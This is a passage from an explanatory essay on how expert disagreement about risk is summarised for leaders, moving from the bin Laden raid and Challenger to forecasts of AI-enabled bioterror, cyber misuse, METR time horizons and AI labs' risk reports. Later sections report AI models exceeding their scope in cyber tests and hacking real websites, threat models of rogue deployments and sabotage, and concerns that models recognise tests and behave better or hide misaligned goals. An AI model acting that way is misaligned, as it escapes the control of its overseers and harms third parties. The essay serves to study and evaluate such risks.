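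Friedman and Zeckhauser also retell a case in which confidence mattered more than probability. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. According to Hayden's memoir, analysts were virtually certain that the reactor was part of a weapons program, but they couldn't find the program's other parts, so Hayden gave the assessment with "low confidence". Bush's policy required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike because the confidence was low. If Hayden had given only a probability, such as 95 percent, Bush would not have heard about the low confidence that decided the matter.

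### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on several accounts of the estimates President Obama heard. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95 percent. Most people said about 80, Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even.

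It isn't clear what Obama meant by that. A week after the raid, he called it "still a 55-45 situation" on television, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). But Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama was only acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that, for choosing between raiding and not raiding, a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single number. If one urn has 40 percent red marbles and another has 80 percent, a marble drawn from an urn picked at random has a 60 percent chance of being red. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally believable should act as if the chance were 60. If a raid is worthwhile at anything above 50 percent, it is worthwhile whether all the advisers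 say 60 or half say 40 and half say 80. On this view, disagreement alone was no reason for Obama to treat the odds as even.

The disagreement could have affected when to act. If another week of surveillance would show whether 40 or 80 percent was the better estimate, waiting would be valuable, because half the time the president would learn that the chance was only 40 percent and call off the raid. If no useful information was coming, waiting would only give bin Laden time to leave. The spread of opinion is the same in both cases, so a president can't use it to decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore recommend giving leaders one probability and one statement of how much it might shift with new information.

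This argument seems right for a single yes-or-no question, but someone still has to decide how much weight each estimate deserves. The plain average of 95, 80, 60, 40 and 30 is 61 percent. Counting everyone who said 80 would raise the average, and giving less weight to the head of the hunt, if he seemed too attached to his team's own lead, would lower it. When staff make these choices before the meeting, the president can't question their choices.

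The argument also doesn't mean that leaders can work from the average of any set of probabilities. Suppose one evaluation team thinks each attempt at an attack has a 1 percent chance of success, another thinks 10 percent, and leaders expect ten independent attempts. Averaging first gives 5.5 percent per attempt and a 43 percent chance of at least one success. Calculating that chance separately from each team's estimate gives about 10 and 65 percent, which average 37 percent. The team preparing a report should average the estimates of the outcome leaders care about, which here is at least one successful attack.

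The raid found bin Laden, but this is weak evidence about whose estimate was best, because his presence was only 2.4 times as likely under an estimate of 95 percent as under one of 40 percent (95 ÷ 40). It is even weaker evidence about whether Obama would have been better off with a single number. The case does show that an experienced leader can find a list of conflicting probabilities confusing, even after long discussion with the people who gave them.

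### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

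The engineers also disagreed with each other. NASA's engineers put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. A report that gave only one view for engineers and one for managers would have hidden a hundredfold disagreement among the engineers.

The loss of Challenger is much better evidence about the estimates than the outcome in Abbottabad was. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 percent. Under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about 0.025 percent, which makes a loss nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

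But the accident doesn't show that a range would have stopped the launch. Feynman collected these probabilities afterward, and the argument the night before the launch was about the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, worried that the rubber seals would not work properly at low temperatures, and the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA officials challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

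According to the commission, the senior officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or that the engineers still objected. Obama had at least heard the dissenters before he decided. It is impossible to know what NASA's senior officials would have done if they had heard the engineers' objections, or which way of presenting them would have been persuasive. A numerical range might not have captured the dissent, because the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when people at the meeting asked him to.

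## How far apart are estimates of misuse and loss-of-control risk?

Estimates of shuttle risk by NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of up to 1,000. In one recent panel's forecasts of a catastrophic epidemic, the middle half of the estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Uncertainty about what a model can do is smaller, though it can exceed a factor of ten. Much of the disagreement about AI risk therefore seems to be about how much harm would follow from a given ability. In other cases, the estimates are for different questions and don't conflict.

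### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent.

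Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

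Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Judging by the experts' own answers, the median forecast should then have risen to about 1.5 percent. Yet it was 0.3 percent again in a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two surveys aren't cleanly comparable, because the panel had changed and the question now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, people may change their minds less than they expect to when a warning sign appears.

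The 200-fold range also comes from the later survey. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at or below 1 in 20,000, and another quarter put it at or above 1 in 100. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is the difference between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who saw only that both panels had a median of 0.3 percent might think the matter was fairly settled. The two flood modelers likewise had nearly equal averages but very different estimates for the same house.

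Some ranges don't show this kind of disagreement. The institute's chart of the 2025 results shows a 95 percent confidence interval around each median, which indicates how precisely the survey measured it. That interval would shrink if the institute surveyed more people, even if they disagreed just as much. An executive who mistook it for the spread of expert opinion would badly underestimate the disagreement.

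Parry and colleagues could also check whether forecasters disagreed because some of them knew more about what AI can do. The same 77 people predicted the result of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 percent and 5.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

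Superforecasters predicted the trial's result most accurately and virologists least accurately, but even people who predicted it well disagreed about the risk of an epidemic. Among the 15 people with the most accurate forecasts of the trial, the middle half of the risk estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a factor of more than 70. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how much novices' laboratory skills affect that risk.

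Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The range became much narrower, but the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts, so they may have converged because of the evidence or because they didn't want to stand out.

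Other estimates look different because they cover different events. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organization GovAI, puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent if AI helps considerably more science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack. The 0.15 percent is half the institute's figure, but the two are compatible because GovAI estimated the risk from lone attackers only, while Parry and colleagues' question also covered groups and laboratory accidents.

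Estimates also depend on how harm is defined. GovAI says the increase amounts to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If AI makes attacks more likely but no deadlier, this implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Two people could therefore agree on the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 and still give estimates of expected deaths that differ more than tenfold.

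Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed that report. GovAI found that their medians were similar to its own, but all had high uncertainty. This pattern is closer to imprecision than to conflict. However, the reviewers were commenting on an existing estimate, which may have pulled their own figures toward it.

Historical data also seems to reduce disagreement. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than experts did. The two groups were closest on natural pathogens, where there are many past epidemics to learn from. The median superforecaster's estimate was 1 percent and the median expert's was 0.85 percent.

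### How nine cyber experts' estimates become one distribution

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

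The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to estimate these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each estimate, the experts assumed that the attackers had an AI model able to complete a particular benchmark task, and the tasks ranged from easy to hard. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again.

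To combine the answers, the researchers first fit a curve to each one. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve's mean is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6. If the curve runs from 10 to 100 attackers and peaks at 20, the mean is about 32. As in the house-raising study, the mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above that value than below it.

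A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

In each draw, the computer takes all the factors from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about others. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks, each with a 10 percent chance. They expect 0.1 and 10 successful attacks, for an average of about 5. If the computer picked an expert at random for each factor, half the draws would give 1 successful attack and the average would fall to about 3. The extremes would also come up less often, so the experts would look less divided than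 they are.

The experts' estimates of quantities spread further apart as the assumed AI model became more capable, but their estimates of probabilities did not. One possible reason is that a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers or the damage they do has no such limit. Another is that nobody knows what success on very hard benchmark tasks would mean for real attacks. The best models at the time completed about 55 percent of the tasks on one benchmark and 12.5 percent on the other, so experts judging the hardest tasks had to imagine models that didn't exist yet. The spread grows when estimates are multiplied, so two experts who differ by a factor of two on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage can differ eightfold on the total.

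Careful experts should give wider ranges when they find that their estimates are far from everyone else's. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges tracked that expert's distance from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less sure of themselves when they were far from the group. Averaging the nine ranges would hide such confident disagreement.

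Some of the spread may have come from simple errors. The baseline assumed little or no use of AI, and one expert gave a value three times lower, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. An evaluation team could catch any such errors by asking the experts about their answers.

The researchers also had an AI model simulate five experts, because people can't supply the thousands of estimates that all nine scenarios need. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did. A company that used simulated experts to save time could therefore get a lower and more confident risk estimate without any new evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures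 for decisions at this stage.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizon measures how well models work on their own. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. It isn't the length of time a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them.

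METR finds a model's horizon, h, by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is therefore the task length at which the predicted chance is one-half. When β is 1, the model has a one-in-three chance of success on a task twice as long as its horizon. Individual tasks follow the curve only loosely. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

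METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

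Such estimates can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

The interval is so wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. METR had about 230 tasks at the time, none of which would have taken a human more than 30 hours, and few were long enough to show where the model begins to fail. In March, METR (2026) analyzed its own method and estimated how much various choices and errors matter.

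| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' estimated horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
| Use of publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, but little change for most models |
| Errors in the human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower if corrected, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

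The published interval covers only the first of these. METR concluded that reasonable choices about the others would generally keep the estimate inside that interval, but that most would lower the horizon. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted failed human attempts, which METR had left out, and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. Leaders can therefore rely more on the rate of progress than on any one model's horizon.

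A precise estimate can also mislead about real work, which is rarely as well defined as METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's horizons at an 80 percent success rate and compared them with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

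Analysts' choices matter just as much for estimates of how fast AI is improving. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, so equally competent analysts could disagree about whether the company has reached it.

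### Loss of control

Published assessments of loss-of-control risk are mostly in words, and they answer different questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. After considering the agents' means, motive and opportunity, METR concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

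When OpenAI released Astra, it described the model as its most aligned yet, citing a test of whether models go beyond what they were asked to do when a task is difficult or impossible. Anthropic instead rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment.

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March 2026 | Could agents inside four companies start a rogue deployment? | Plausibly a small one, but not a highly robust one |
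| Anthropic, August 2026 | How high is the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings? | "Low" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | How often does Astra exceed its scope in this test? | 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards |

All three answers could be right. A small rogue deployment that people soon discover and shut down isn't a catastrophe, so METR's conclusion is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe. A model can be its developer's most aligned so far and still pose more risk than its predecessors because it is more capable. The answers also cover different models, and in May METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

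The gap between METR and the companies is hard to measure because "plausibly" isn't a probability and "low" has no stated upper limit. OpenAI's 0 percent looks more exact, but how much it shows depends on the number of cases. If there were 100, a model that oversteps 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

The companies also had some influence over what METR could publish, because they could withdraw from the project without public notice and redact information about themselves. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but stands by its conclusions. The published report may therefore understate how much METR's staff and the companies disagreed.

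### Which disagreements could testing settle?

More testing helps most with sampling noise. The success rates of 6.6 and 5.2 percent in the trial with novices represent only about five people in one group and four in the other. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 13 percent, so the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. A trial would need roughly 430 people per group, by the standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. A company could run a trial of that size, though it would be expensive.

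Testers can also fix a saturated test by adding harder tasks, though the benefit may not last. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the upper limit for the later Opus 4.6 was about 5.5 times the estimate (66 ÷ 12). As long as horizons grow tenfold a year, testers will have to keep adding much longer tasks to keep the intervals from widening.

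Two teams can also get different results from the same model because one tries harder to draw out its abilities. METR tries different tools and settings on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and checks that the model had enough computing budget. A team that skipped this might report a lower figure. The teams could settle such a disagreement fairly easily by swapping setups and rerunning the tests. But a better setup might always exist, so a poor result is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a good result is that it has one.

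Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognizes it and behaves differently than it would in real use. The same error would affect every run, and the extra data would make a wrong answer look more certain. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but warned that its approach would need considerable work as models became more capable. Researchers would need different kinds of evidence to settle whether a model behaves differently when tested, and evaluators may disagree about how much weight to give each kind.

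Which threats a forecast should count and how it should measure harm depend on what leaders need to know. For example, they may or may not want it to include laboratory accidents, and they may want the expected number of deaths or the chance of more than 100,000. Testing a model can't settle these choices. Disagreement that comes from them is often the easiest to remove, because a company could ask every forecaster the same question before paying for more tests.

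Even then, people would disagree about how many attackers there are, what they want and how well defenses would work, and testing a model provides little evidence about any of these. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave an idea of how much a better trial might help. Their median forecast of a major outbreak was 0.3 percent if a repeat of the trial found that only 5 percent of the novices with AI succeeded, and 1.3 percent if it found that 50 percent did. A tenfold difference in the trial's result would change the median forecast about fourfold, while the middle half of the original forecasts covered a 200-fold range.

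## What happens to disagreement before it reaches lab leaders?

Leaders rarely see disagreement this wide unfiltered. Evaluators first decide whom to ask, what answers to allow, which odd answers to check and what to put in the summary, and each step can remove some of the disagreement. The best-documented case is a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Five of them at first gave an answer that didn't fit the company's conclusion, but Anthropic later reported that nobody had disagreed with that conclusion.

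### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then the company's capability threshold for automated AI research. Benchmarks could no longer settle the question. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling the ability out, and came close to the maximum on most of another set. According to the model's system card, a document describing the model and the company's tests of it, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey.

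The survey asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven chose the lowest option, "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic sent direct messages to the five who gave other answers. It said afterward that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its February risk report then stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

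METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this was inaccurate. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it moved the criticism from the main part of its updated review to an appendix.

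Anthropic's explanation for the other four is plausible. It had in mind a colleague who could handle long, ambiguous projects, but someone could easily have thought the question was about short tasks, which the model already did well. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It still worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

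Following up only on the high answers also biases the result, even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 3 of 16 people really think the chance is above 50 percent, and everyone has a one-in-five chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 5 people will give a high answer: 2.4 of those 3 and 2.6 of the other 13. If the company questions those 5 and corrects every mistake, 2.4 high answers will remain. That is closer to the true number than 5, so the follow-up was worth doing. But the remaining error makes the risk look lower, because nobody questions the people who chose "unlikely" by mistake. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by also messaging the 11 people who gave low answers.

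METR considered the answer options a more serious problem than the follow-up. The lowest option, "unlikely," covered 0 to 50 percent, so 16 people who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was 1 percent. Leaders may need to know which of these people believe. If a safeguard costs a twentieth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth having whenever the chance of that harm is above 5 percent. Even if all 16 people had chosen "unlikely" from the start, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

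The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Participants read in the title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought these problems and the small number of participants were minor issues.

Anthropic treated conflicting test results differently from conflicting answers by employees. It tested several versions of the model saved during training and, for its overall assessment, counted the scores that any of them achieved. A high test score therefore raised the company's estimate, while a high answer from an employee led to a follow-up question. The difference is partly justified, because a person can misread a question, while a model seldom does well on a hard task by accident. But Anthropic ended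 up accepting the more worrying result when test scores conflicted and the less worrying view when employees disagreed.

The survey also asked how much more productive the model made people, and Anthropic did publish the spread of those answers. They ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. One person therefore reported getting 1.3 times as much done as before, and another eight times as much. Staff may not be good at estimating this, but readers can see that the staff disagreed.

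### From five dissenters to "very low"

Anthropic did disclose the five answers in the detailed part of the system card, so how much readers learned about them depended on which parts they read.

| Where | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| System card, detailed account | Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up with them |
| System card, account of the release decision | None of the 16 believed the model could do the job, but some thought powerful enough tooling would bring it close |
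| Risk report, survey result | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
| Risk report, executive summary | The model is "far from" fully automating research in key fields |
| Risk report, overall label | "Very low" risk |

Most of these steps are defensible on their own. The last two also concern broader questions than the survey did. A model could replace an entry-level researcher without being able to automate a whole field, and could automate a field without causing a catastrophe. So someone could disagree about the threshold and still agree that the risk was very low. But a reader who saw only the label would not have known that the main evidence was a survey, or that a third of the participants had at first answered differently.

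The risk report also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which METR thought slightly overstated the result. The omission matters because some of the remaining disagreement was about tools. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental setup as with the standard one, so employees who agreed about the model could still have disagreed about how much its tools would improve in three months.

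Elsewhere in the risk report, Anthropic acknowledged disagreement but gave no figures. It wrote that the probabilities of harm from automated research were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. In a table, it labeled the risk that AI would help someone create new biological or chemical weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". That is more informative than "low" alone, but just below the table, it summarized the risks in all its categories as "low".

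The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model based on a survey of its own employees. He still agreed with the decision to release it under its existing safeguards, and thought other companies' procedures were worse.

### Adding safeguards without settling the question

A company can make a disagreement matter less by acting as if the more worrying answer were true. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological and other weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, although it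 had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

Under a rule like this, leaders need to know whether anyone has a good reason to think the model might be dangerous, not the average estimate or how many people hold each view. A single well-argued dissent can be enough, so it matters if one is lost before it reaches the executives. The drawbacks of this approach grow as models improve, however, because evaluators can rule out less and less, and safeguards also block some legitimate users.

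Anthropic took a similar precaution with Opus 4.6. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than that one, so that it wouldn't have to depend on difficult, subjective judgments about the research threshold. Such a report examines whether a model might deliberately tamper with the work of an AI company, a government or another organization in a way that could lead to a catastrophe. A model that crossed the threshold would have needed this report and a certain level of security. Opus 4.6 already had the security, so once Anthropic had written the report, it had both required safeguards regardless of which employees were right.

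Although Anthropic had removed subjective judgment from the decision about whether to write a report, the report still relied on much the same judgment from employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the main evidence for limits on the model's ability to work autonomously was again a small staff survey. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

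A disagreement over a capability threshold can also stop mattering because the company redefines the threshold. Anthropic's current threshold concerns replacing its entire research staff, not an entry-level researcher. By the time of the August risk report, substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In February, such answers would have been evidence that the model was at the threshold, but under the new definition they no longer are.

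Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. The new thresholds may measure danger better, but a leader who hears "below the threshold" before and after such a change could easily miss that the evaluators have become more worried.

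### What the reviewers changed

Reviewers can restore some of the disagreement that a report leaves out. Anthropic first tried this with a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by employees who had not written it and one by METR.

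Both groups of reviewers could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. After they commented on the 20 August draft, the company coordinated further edits with them. Anthropic (2025) said these edits clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards. The company was unusually open in publishing the internal review, which let anyone compare its conclusion with the objections of its own staff.

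METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic also let it read a draft of the internal review, which METR listed among the non-public evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the argument. METR thought there was a lack of good evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, and that the model might recognize some tests and behave better in them than it otherwise would.

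METR also rated the individual claims. It agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, and mostly agreed about the other three. But it was uncertain about one of the argument's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Leaders could reasonably care more about that rating than about all the others, because much of the reassuring evidence came from those tests.

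METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that the evidence there was inadequate to show that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict based on that evidence alone. Anthropic privately gave METR more information, which helped but was not enough. METR ultimately agreed with the verdict because of its own tests, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

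Anthropic's executives didn't have that last piece of evidence when they decided to release the model. The sabotage review also relied partly on evidence they didn't have. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. METR's agreement in the spring is therefore good evidence that the verdict was right, but weaker evidence that the executives had good grounds for it in February.

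METR's rating scale can hide this distinction. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. If METR agrees with the conclusion for its own reasons, the report by definition has no critical problems, however weak its argument is. METR wrote that it might have called some problems critical if it had not had outside evidence. An executive who saw only that METR had found no critical problems could wrongly conclude that the company's argument was sound.

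METR also softened some of its objections during the review. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first thought the report gave too little information about the scan, but downgraded the objection after Anthropic privately shared more results. The scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and staff had done a basic check of those themselves.

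In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a second task had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors. A single final rating would not show both changes.

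Anthropic's verdict stayed the same after the reviews in all three cases, perhaps because it was right each time, as METR thought. The reviews were also not well placed to change a decision, since METR didn't officially begin reviewing the automated-research section until 6 March, after the release. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review or redacted sensitive information from it, but did neither, and METR was free to tell people that a review was under way. The review did lead Anthropic to plan a correction to its account of the survey.

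### How uncertainty changed a label

In August 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict on the risk from misalignment because it had become less sure of it. Until then it had called the risk "very low", with some qualifications. In April, it said the risk from Claude Mythos Preview was "very low" but higher than for earlier models. In June, it corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 because the executive summary gave the risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). An executive who read only the summary before the correction would have got the wrong verdict, and the error would have been hard to notice because, as Mowshowitz points out, neither label seems to have a strict definition.

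The August risk report raised the label to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models are supposed to attack only simulated targets. Mowshowitz writes that in one set of tests Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents.

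The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The risk report covered events only up to 15 July, but Anthropic let problems it found after that date affect the label.

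Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a label of "very low". Both statements can be true, because greater doubt about an argument can raise the risk even if the argument is unchanged. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the company's argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. If leaders are 99 percent sure of the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 5,000 (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01). If they become only 90 percent sure, it rises to about 1 in 900. The most likely figure is still 1 in 10,000, but the average is more than five times as high as before. Uncertainty raised the expected damage to the house in Selinsgrove in much the same way.

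A single word can't convey all of this. "Low" could mean that the evaluators' best guess had risen, or that it had stayed the same while they grew less sure of it. Leaders might want stronger safeguards if the best guess had risen. If the evaluators had only grown less sure, leaders might also want someone to look for other incidents that the company had missed.

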